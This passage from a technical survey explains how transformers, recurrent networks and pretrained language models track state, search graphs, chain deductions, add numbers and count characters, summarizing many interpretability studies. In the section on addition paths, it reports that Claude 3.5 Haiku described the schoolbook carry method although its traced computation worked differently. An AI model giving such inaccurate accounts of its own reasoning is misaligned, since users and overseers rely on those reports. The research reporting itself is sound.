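Networks with recurrent layers handled sequences longer than those in training at the first three levels, and to a limited extent at the fourth. Transformers failed on longer sequences even at the easiest level, and at the hardest they failed even on sequences of the training length. This last failure is not inevitable, since Liu and colleagues' best runs succeeded on five-item shuffles. Frontier language models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well at the first two levels, but at the other two their accuracy fell as length increased, to nearly zero on the hardest problems.

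Some recurrent networks track state poorly. Many recent designs use a linear update, which is faster to train. To compute parity, such a network can multiply its state by −1 whenever it reads a 1, but this requires an update matrix that depends on the input and has a negative eigenvalue. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) found in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that a one-layer linear network learned to combine permutations once its matrix could depend on the input.

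The need for negative eigenvalues is less strict than it seemed. An earlier theorem had shown that linear networks without them can't compute parity, but in the 2026 benchmark such networks succeeded at the third level. The benchmark paper notes that the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and it constructs a network of this kind that computes parity by exploiting rounding. It does not show that the trained networks work this way.

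### Two mechanisms for tracking permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated which shortcut is used by trained transformers. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models, some pretrained on text and some with random weights, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after every shuffle.

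To follow information through the layers, they changed the first action in a sequence, which changed the final answer. They then restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to some later one, and measured whether the original answer came back. The number of positions that must be restored depends on the algorithm. For a sequence of eight actions, the numbers are as follows.

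| Restored after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tree of actions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The trained models matched the exponential growth of the tree. The length of sequence for which linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a value from activations, could recover the final order also grew exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updates or of an algorithm that computes the whole answer in a fixed number of layers.

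Some of the models used what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, which composes whole permutations in a tree. The rest used a parity-associative algorithm, which computes the parity of the permutation in the early layers and uses a tree only for the remaining information. Two models could use different algorithms even if their training differed only in the order of the data.

Patching distinguishes the two mechanisms when changing the first action also changes the final parity. If the parity stays the same, both kinds of model show the pattern of a tree. If the parity changes, restoring the original activations at the early positions of a parity-associative model after about the fifth layer recovers part of the original answer, but with the wrong parity. This happens because the last position already contains a parity computed from the changed input.

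The parity-associative models also had attention heads that mainly attended to odd permutations, as a network would need to do to count them. In one model for three objects, a head attended significantly more to odd than to even permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most 3% for any head in a comparable associative model. From around the second layer, a probe on the parity-associative model gave the correct order a probability of about one third. This is the probability expected from knowing only the parity, since three of the six possible orders are even and three are odd.

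For three objects, the alternating sum above would give the complete answer in a fixed number of layers. The parity-associative models use only the first half of that method, perhaps because parity is easier to learn than the rest. These models learned the parity for all 100 positions first and only then the order, much as the group networks described earlier learned the sign representation first. Associative models learned both together, usually converged faster, and generalized better to longer sequences, but their accuracy still dropped steeply not far beyond the training length.

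Architecture and starting weights had the most influence on which algorithm a model learned, and size had little. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues could also control the outcome by first training models on a different task. Models first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, even Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models first trained to predict tokens in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative algorithm. Training models to predict random tokens first had no effect.

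The account of how information moves between positions is convincing because several kinds of evidence support it. However, Li and colleagues do not explain how a layer multiplies two permutations to combine two groups of actions. They describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a given algorithm. They also don't know exactly what the parity-associative models compute besides parity when there are five objects.

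### Writing down the intermediate states

A transformer can avoid shortcuts by outputting each state before computing the next. Each state then becomes part of its input, so the next step needs only the latest state and one more action. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this, with attention that favoured recent tokens, the networks had perfect accuracy on parity strings longer than those in training.

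Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much training data this saves. Adding 2, 1, 0, 3 and 4 modulo 5 gives the running sums 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. A network might have to output only the final 0, all the running sums after reading the whole input, or each sum as soon as it reads the corresponding number. The table shows the fewest training examples with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded, for sequences of up to 20 numbers.

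| | Sums written after the input | Sums output while reading |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1,700 | 2 million |
| LSTM | 68,100 | 80 |

The transformer needed over a thousand times as much data when it did not have access to its own earlier sums. It failed at this length when trained only on the final answer. The LSTM showed the opposite pattern, probably because it has to store the whole input before it can start producing output.

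Written steps did not make the transformer learn one procedure for all lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the data needed to learn each length separately with the data needed to learn them together:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{sum of the examples needed for each length separately}}{\text{examples needed for all lengths together}}$$

κ is above 1 if the network reuses what it learns at one length for the others. For transformers with written sums, κ was only 0.28, so training one network on all lengths took more than three times as much data as training a separate network for each. For recurrent networks, κ was well above 1 in the formats that suited them. These values are indirect evidence about the mechanism, but κ also predicted which networks would handle longer sequences.

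Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, explain why written steps may not be enough. They analysed the step-by-step procedures that can be expressed in C-RASP, the counting dialect of RASP. Theory and experiments suggest that these are the procedures transformers can learn in a way that works at any length. They proved that with a fixed vocabulary, such procedures can't solve any problem outside TC⁰, however many steps they write. Tracking shuffles of five cups is probably one of those problems.

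The theorem does not rule out parity, but the format of the steps still matters. Kraus and colleagues' procedure for parity alternates between writing "even" and "odd" until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101 it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last word is the answer. The network only has to compare the two counts, not track its position in the input.

In harder tasks, transformers have trouble finding a particular position and the latest of several values written for it. To make positions easier to find, Kraus and colleagues give each one its own label, from a supply of labels that grows with the input. To find the latest value, the network records changes instead of values. Suppose it has recorded that a position changed from cup A to cup B twice and from B to A once. B has arrived twice and left once, so B is there now. The network can work this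 out by counting, without knowing which change was the most recent. Kraus and colleagues proved that with both methods, a transformer can learn to carry out any computation at any length, under idealized assumptions about training.

The experiments used six-layer transformers trained on sequences of up to 30 steps and tested on up to 60. On parity, recording changes was enough for reliable answers at twice the training length, while ordinary written steps failed. On shuffles of five objects, labels alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results.

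Real text rarely reveals every state. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned permutation tracking into programs that rearrange variables and occasionally print some of them. Linear recurrent networks capable of tracking state did well, but transformers still failed. Linear recurrent networks could do worse than non-linear ones when they could not observe every action and had to rely on the occasional printed states.

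## Searching graphs and chaining reasoning steps

When a network tracks a state, the input determines every update, but a graph search may require it to choose among several edges leading away from the current node. The right edge can depend on nodes many edges away.

Path finding in a tree is a simple example. The input lists the edges in random order, followed by a goal and the root:

5→7, 1→3, 2→4, 3→6, 1→2, 2→5; goal 7; root 1

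The correct output is the path 1, 2, 5, 7. At node 1 the network has to choose between 2 and 3, and the edges leaving node 1 aren't enough to determine which of them leads to 7. Starting from the goal is easier, because every node in a tree has at most one parent. The parent of 7 is 5, the parent of 5 is 2, and the parent of 2 is the root, node 1, so the path must go through 2.

Each of these lookups depends on the result of the previous one, so it must happen in a later layer. A single chain of lookups advances by one edge per layer, and the network must finish the chain before it writes the 2.

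### Climbing backward from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths through random binary trees with 16 nodes. The goal was always a leaf, a node without children. After training on 150,000 trees, the network wrote the whole path to the goal correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

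The network traces the path backward from the goal. In the first layer, the head copies the start of every edge to the position of the edge's end, so that one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the final position. In each later layer, the head finds the edge that ends at the most recently found node and copies that edge's start. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a deduction head. It is an induction head in reverse, retrieving the token before the match instead of the one after it. For the tree above, the steps are as follows.

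| Layer | Edge found | Node copied to the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 7 (the goal) |
| 2 | 5→7 | 5 |
| 3 | 2→5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1→2 | 1 (the root) |

Six layers are enough to climb five edges. The first choice is the hardest, because after writing the 2, the network runs again with one fewer edge to climb.

Linear probes recovered both ends of an edge from its second position perfectly after the first layer, and almost never before it. To test whether the network uses this information as described, Brinkmann and colleagues applied causal scrubbing. This method replaces an activation with one from another input on which, if the account is right, it should mean the same thing. The third layer's head, for example, should supply only the node two edges above the goal. They therefore replaced its output with the output from a different tree that had the same node in that place. The share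 of performance that survives is

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{guess}}}{L_{\text{network}} - L_{\text{guess}}}$$

where L is the loss and $L_{\text{guess}}$ is the loss from giving every answer the same probability. For paths of up to five edges, close to 100% survived. This is strong evidence, because the swap could change everything about the tree except the one node that should matter.

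### Goals more than five edges away

On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still passed this test, but those in the last two did not. The network has two other mechanisms for these cases.

The first is to run partial searches at other positions. The network uses the positions of tokens whose information it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. At each of these positions, it tends to climb from a particular node, even before the goal appears in the input. Suppose the network has climbed from the goal G to C and then B at the final position, and from B to E and then A at a comma's position. It can then copy the comma's result to the final position and reach A in one step.

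A probe recovered these partial paths with an F1 score of 0.93 (1 would be perfect). Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these positions after the fourth layer with activations from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, hardly any at five, and a large effect beyond that. The network therefore uses the stored paths, although the test doesn't show exactly how it joins them.

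The second is a fallback heuristic in the last two layers. For every edge that does not start at the current node, the heads raise the logit of the edge's start and lower the logit of its end. They also lower the logits of nodes already on the path. A child of the current node that has children of its own gets the increase without the decrease. In the example, this favours 5 over the leaf 4 at node 2, but it doesn't help at node 1, since 2 and 3 both have children. The heuristic works best on long paths, which leave few of the 16 nodes for side branches. The evidence comes from probes and the heads' effect on the logits, without a separate causal test.

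Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Their first observations suggest that other edge orders produce similar mechanisms that use different positions as working memory.

### Expanding the set of reachable nodes

In a directed acyclic graph, where edges have a direction and never form a loop, a node can have several parents, so working backward from the goal also involves choices. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers to predict the next node on a path through such a graph.

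They found that the networks search from every node at once. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges sets that overlap. If the set for node 1 contains 3 and the set for node 3 contains 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for node 1. Searches can also run backward, with each position storing nodes that can reach its node. The number of steps a set covers can double at every layer, as in the tree of actions that transformers use to track permutations. Brinkmann and colleagues' network merges paths in a similar way, but only at a few positions.

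To find this algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and marked those that affected the answer. They then altered the input to determine what information each marked weight depended on. In almost all the graphs they tested, an unbroken chain of merges linked the output to the nodes on the path. An untrained network had no such chains. They acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute too, because the method excludes attention that fits neither merging nor copying from nodes reachable from the start or goal.

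The same idea has a compact form in matrix algebra. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and along the diagonal. An entry of $A^k$ is then positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k edges apart. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer that has to decide which nodes are connected. If its vectors contain $A^p$, the attention scores contain $A^p A^p = A^{2p}$, and multiplying by the copied values gives

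$$A^{2p}A^p = A^{3p}$$

Each layer triples the range, so L layers cover distances of up to $3^L$ edges. This limit is provably exact when no weight is negative. Even without this restriction, trained two-layer models were at least 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to nine edges apart and unreliable beyond that.

### Turning distance in a graph into coordinates

*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different mechanism for two-layer transformers. The networks found shortest paths in unseen undirected graphs of up to ten nodes with 99.42% accuracy. A one-layer network could not learn the task.

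Their account starts from the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. The line graph's normalized Laplacian is a matrix with 1 on its diagonal and the entry $-1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$ for joined nodes i and j, which have $d_i$ and $d_j$ neighbours. Its eigenvectors with small positive eigenvalues change slowly across the line graph, so they can serve as coordinates that place nearby edges of the original graph close together.

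For the path 1–2–3–4, the matrix for the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}&0\\-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}&1&-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\\0&-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its smallest positive eigenvalue is 1, with the eigenvector (0.71, 0, −0.71), which puts the three edges in order along a line. To go from node 2 to node 4, the algorithm compares the edges at the current node with the edges at the goal. Edge 2–3 is 0.71 away from edge 3–4, and edge 1–2 is 1.41 away, so the algorithm moves to node 3. It repeats this until it reaches the goal.

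In the trained networks, some heads in the second layer attended mainly to edges at the current node and others to edges at the goal. Distances between edges in the network's first-layer output correlated strongly with the spectral distances (0.92 in the four-head network). But spectral distances reflect how far apart edges are in the graph, so a network that stored ordinary distances might show a similar correlation. Cohen and colleagues did not intervene on the embeddings to test this.

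The spectral algorithm got 99.32% accuracy when run without a network. It needed only one eigenvector for about 80% of the graphs and used more for the others. The accuracy is inflated if the number of eigenvectors for each graph was chosen by checking when the algorithm succeeded, which a network can't do.

The paper's best test of this account checks whether the network must be wider than the largest number of edges, which is 45 for ten nodes. Networks of width 64 and above learned the task, and one of width 32 did not. The width-32 network succeeded when graphs had at most 25 edges but failed with 35. These results fit the account, but any mechanism that needs a separate direction for each edge would have much the same width requirement.

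### Deduction with written steps

A chain of logical rules is also a path in a graph. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models*, gave a network five shuffled rules, such as A→B and B→C, and asked whether another rule followed from them. The network had to write the chain in order and finish with 1 for yes or 0 for no. It had two layers with one attention head each and no MLP layers. After training on 3,072 of about 469 billion possible examples, it got every step and the final answer right on nearly all problems. Only about 20% of training runs reached this accuracy within 250 epochs, and the analysis covers those runs.

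The network works in three stages:

1. Having written A, it finds the rule that begins with A and writes its conclusion, B.
2. It copies B forward, finds the rule that begins with B, and starts the next step with it.
3. At the end, it checks whether the conclusion in question appears among the conclusions it has written.

The first two stages use induction heads. The evidence is weaker than Brinkmann and colleagues' because it consists of attention patterns and decoded activations, with no ablation or patching, but the order of learning fits the account. In one run, the network wrote every chain correctly by epoch 50, when the accuracy of its final yes-or-no answers was still close to chance.

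This network chains forward and the tree network chains backward. Each works in the direction where it never has to choose between steps, because a letter begins at most one rule and a tree node has only one parent. A transformer that writes out its steps can also use both directions. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can learn to write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

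When searching forward and searching backward both require choosing between branches, a network can write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch and backs up at a dead end. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a two-layer transformer can do this efficiently. The first layer stores the previous token at each position. In the second layer, one head gives a high score to the current node's unvisited children, and another gives a lower score to the node from which the search first reached the current node.

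Suppose a search of the tree above has written 1, 2, 4, 2. The forward head gives 5 the highest score, because 4 is already in the trace. In the other head, the trip to 4 and the return cancel, leaving 1 as the node to back up to. The network goes to 5 because the forward score is higher. With one layer, the product of heads, width and numerical precision would have to grow with the square of the number of nodes.

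Ma and Sojoudi also proved that gradient-based training finds this second layer when the first is fixed and the training data consists of relabelled copies of one small graph. Because the proof assumes this carefully chosen curriculum, it does not show that ordinary training would find the same weights.

A network can also reach the right answer by writing more steps than it needs. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) constructs a one-layer network that gets almost the full reward for finding the end of a chain, although most of its steps move backward.

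### How the training graphs affect the algorithm

The training graphs can determine whether a network learns to search. Saparov and colleagues compared networks trained on three kinds of graph. In simple random graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead. A network trained on star-shaped graphs did better, but its results were uneven. A network trained on graphs with an even spread of distances and no useful shortcuts was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

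Ye and colleagues found a failure with a different cause. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes. The transformers were almost perfect on similar graphs but failed on almost every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes. Two layers should be enough for these graphs, since distances within each chain never exceed nine. The transformers had partly learned a shortcut, predicting that two nodes are connected if both have many edges.

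Ye and colleagues traced the shortcut to graphs in the training data with distances beyond the network's range. Matrix powers can't connect such distant nodes, so the shortcut lowers the loss. When they removed those graphs, standard transformers also handled the separate chains. Training only on graphs that are too easy causes problems too. A one-layer model with a range of three edges failed on longer chains after training only on graphs with distances of up to two.

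Maltoni and Ferrara found a shortcut in an earlier version of their dataset. Examples with the answer "no" always contained one more distinct letter than those with the answer "yes", and a network trained without written steps learned to count letters. After they removed this clue, even a larger network trained on ten times as much data memorized the training examples and did no better than chance on new ones.

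The mechanisms differ partly because the tasks do. Backward chaining suits trees, while merging sets suits graphs in which nodes have several parents. The networks also differ in depth, size and input format, so we can't attribute the difference to the graphs alone. The most consistent finding is that an early layer gathers the two ends of each edge at one position. This happens in the tree and shortest-path networks and in Ma and Sojoudi's construction.

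### Longer chains

Merging sets should let six layers search much further than five edges, so the number of layers is often not the tightest limit. But training may not find the algorithm. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random seeds for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not reliably need less training. Networks that learned to look up to 12 steps ahead also succeeded at 13 and 14 steps, but not beyond, perhaps because they did not merge the largest sets available at each layer.

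Writing out a depth-first search reduced the required number of layers to three, but training still became harder on larger graphs. These experiments used small networks trained from scratch, so they are weak evidence about what much larger models can learn.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, separated finding a search strategy from carrying it out. They used star-shaped graphs with branches of equal length, and the model had to name the first node on the branch that ends at the goal. Each model trained on a single branch length, so it could not learn short searches first. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch succeeded with branches of three nodes but not four, and adding layers didn't help. The transformer's attention moved backward from the goal along the path, as in the tree network.

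Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could search five nodes ahead without writing out steps. Models trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing, but models that learned the strategy on shorter branches could use it on branches of up to eight. When a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B failed on longer branches, 95% of its wrong answers were other nodes on the correct branch, as would happen if it climbed backward and stopped too early. With written steps, models learned to search 20 nodes ahead within 20 training updates.

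A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, which might let it extend a search without writing anything. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained such networks to follow eight edges using either eight or six loops. Their intermediate predictions reached the same final node by different routes and stayed there when the loops continued. Researchers therefore can't assume that each loop follows one more edge, even when every loop uses the same weights.

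## The same algorithms in pretrained language models

Most of the networks described so far learned a single task. A pretrained language model acquires skills such as addition by learning to predict the next token of ordinary text. It may resemble a small network in its representation (how it stores the inputs), its algorithm (the steps it goes through) or its circuit (which heads and neurons carry out those steps). Researchers find shared representations most often, but two networks can share a representation without sharing an algorithm or a circuit.

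### Numbers as waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add two numbers of up to 260. It got 99.7% of the test sums right. They then wrote its logits as a sum of waves, as Nanda and colleagues had done for modular addition. Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. A wave of period 2 separates even answers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 depends only on the last digit. The logits also contained much longer waves, which favour numbers of about the right size.

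To test whether the model needs these waves, they removed the long or the short ones from the outputs of its layers.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers therefore mainly supply the size of the answer, and attention does more to determine its last digit. Consistent with this, removing long waves from the MLP layers gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but ended in the right digit. Removing short waves from attention gave answers that were off by less than 6.

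The short waves come from pretraining. GPT-2-XL trained on the same sums from random weights had none and reached only 94.4% accuracy. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch got 54% right, but 100% in all five runs when it started with pretrained number embeddings. Small networks trained on modular addition develop waves without pretraining. Their frequencies look arbitrary, whereas the periods in the pretrained model suit decimal notation.

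Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they did not fine-tune. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they could examine only the answers. The errors were all multiples of 10, which is weak evidence of waves because forgetting a carry also produces such errors.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a number a between 0 and 99:

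$$C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\Big]\qquad\text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

Here C is a fitted matrix. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call this combination of a line and four circles a generalized helix. The line is needed to distinguish numbers such as 95 and 195, which have the same position on all four circles.

They tested the formula by patching GPT-J. In a run on a different sum, they replaced the vector for the first number with the correct one, which raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. Patching in only the helix's nine numbers raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. This is strong evidence for the helix representation, at least in addition. On integer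 division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the model probably stores numbers in other ways too.

The evidence for a shared algorithm is less complete. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for a and b to the final token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs to the 4,587 most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. But they could not isolate how the MLP layers turn two helices into one, which is the step that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. The Clock is also disputed even in small networks. The results therefore support the view that the model adds angles on circles, but they do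 not show which method it uses.

Unlike Nanda and colleagues' one-layer network, the circuit spreads its computation over many layers, and its attention mostly moves numbers instead of multiplying their coordinates.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each raise the logits of some plausible answers.

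In Llama3-8B, a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers retained 96% of the model's performance when everything else was replaced with averages. Performance was measured by the correct answer's logit relative to the highest one. About 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers were enough. One of these neurons is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern, although it accepted fairly loose matches.

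Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. This shows that the rules affect the answers to the problems they cover. But the number of rules does not predict when the model fails, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right. The rules' combined effect on the correct logit was slightly weaker in the failures.

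The helix and heuristics accounts are largely compatible as descriptions of individual neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could follow the peak of a wave with a long period. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism. The accounts disagree more about how the neurons work together. If the model adds numbers by representing them on circles, the same circles should be useful wherever it needs a sum, but there is no reason to expect this if it uses a collection of unrelated rules.

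### One path for size and another for the last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They approximated its MLP layers with 30 million features, which are artificial neurons that are rarely active and often have a recognizable meaning. The features for this sum form two paths:

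- One path combines "near 36" with "near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- The other combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model doesn't have to carry a 1. But when asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which does carry a 1.

The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in an addition table. A model can't skip this step by using a single neuron to detect a sum such as 5, because a neuron adds a contribution from each number before applying its non-linear function. If the total is positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be positive for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the totals for those two pairs add up to the same amount as the totals for the first two.

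The same feature is active in text that contains no explicit addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses the step, but they found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

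These paths resemble the long and short waves in GPT-2-XL. They also resemble the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem in small modular networks, since each path narrows the answer and only one number fits both. The feature graph does not show whether the table of last digits depends on rotation around a circle. It also contains none of the carry circuits that small networks use to add digit by digit. Tokenization may partly explain such differences between models. GPT-J and Llama read a number such as 59 as one token, while Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately and must therefore take extra steps, as Kantamneni and Tegmark point out.

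### Adding months in base ten

Language models represent the months as points on a circle with 12 positions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It does not move halfway round the circle, which is the obvious method given the results from small networks.

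They showed this by patching a few directions of the residual stream at layer 18, where the model combines the inputs. Copying these directions from a run on 6 + 8 into any question about months should produce February. These patches gave the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Conversely, copying from the August question into an ordinary sum should produce 14. Over 60% of these patches gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none gave a month. A circle with 12 positions could not produce this result, because 2 and 14 would be the same point on it.

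The patches also show that when the model got a question about months wrong, it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month. For these questions, such as twenty months after October, patching still produced the correct sum (30 in this case) 63% of the time.

Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP layer, that add in questions about months, weekdays and hours as well as in plain sums. Each cluster of these neurons computes the sum on a circle with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Directions learned from plain sums could steer the answers about months, but only when the researchers made the periodic signals ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, where much of the team works, therefore calls the account compelling but incomplete.

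This is the best evidence so far that a pretrained model has a reusable adder and not only unrelated rules. The model may still use narrow rules in other layers, since Nikankin and colleagues found important neurons in 16 of them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) goes further and calls the circuit a "truly general and reliable algorithm". The range of tasks supports "general", but "reliable" is harder to support because the model answers only 82% of questions about months correctly, even when the offset is at most a year.

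The result also shows the risk of inferring an algorithm from a representation. The model does represent the months in a circle, but at the final token the circle appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition.

### Induction heads

The match is closer for induction heads, which also appeared in the small copying networks described earlier. If a text has mentioned "Professor Okafor" and reaches "Professor" again, an induction head attends to "Okafor" and raises that word's logit. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use patterns in its prompt.

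Researchers define an induction head by what it does, so finding one in a large model establishes that part of the algorithm but not the rest of the circuit. In the small networks, one head in the first layer supplied the previous token, but a large model could supply it through several heads or layers. The features that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku can't show how that model does it, because their method takes the attention patterns as given. The method can show that the model copied "Okafor" but not why a head attended to it.

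### Counting characters to place line breaks

Predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width involves counting characters. Suppose a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42. If the next word needs 10, including the space before it, the language model should predict a new line. But the model receives tokens, not characters, and its input doesn't specify the width.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters so far in a line of text. The model represents the count as a position along a curve in the residual stream. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in the average positions for counts from 1 to 150. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts apart, and a separate direction for each count, which would take 150 dimensions.

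The model also stores the width of earlier lines on a curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that they attend to the previous line break when the current count is slightly below the width. If both curves were a single circle, a head with an offset of ε characters would give a count i and a width k the score

$$\cos\big(w(i+\varepsilon-k)\big)$$

which is largest when ε characters remain. The Clock algorithm scores possible answers with the same formula. The real curves are more complicated, and the model needs several heads with different offsets. One head alone, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

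Interventions support this account. Deleting the six dimensions had a much larger effect when the next token was a line break than otherwise. Replacing the stored count with the average vector for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's counting circuit has to add up token lengths, and it uses many attention heads to do so, whereas in the small counting networks described earlier, one head could measure how often a symbol occurred. The five main heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku's first layer predict the count with an R² (fraction of variance explained) of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97.

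T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open-weight models, using text wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² for the count |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 |
| GPT-2 models | 12.3% to 19.7% | 0.363 (one model) |

Size does not explain the differences, since Pythia-410m did far better than GPT-2-XL, which is several times larger. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters more. The stronger models had smooth curves, but usually in somewhat later layers than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study replicated only the representation, because it did not intervene on the curves. Principal components also tend to turn any smoothly changing quantity into an arc.

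*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* moves this task from a large model to a small transformer trained to break lines at one fixed width. The curve representing the character count formed at about the time the network began to place breaks accurately. Deleting this curve had no effect early in training but a growing effect later. Because the width was fixed, the network did not need to infer it from earlier lines, so this version leaves out part of the original problem.

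### Identifying an indirect object

In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-2 small predicts this word with a circuit of several classes of attention heads that pass information along in stages.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers only on indirect object identification. The input is a start token, two names, one of those names repeated, and a marker, and the network must then output the other name. A one-layer transformer with two attention heads and no MLP was always correct, while one with a single head gave each name a probability of about 50%.

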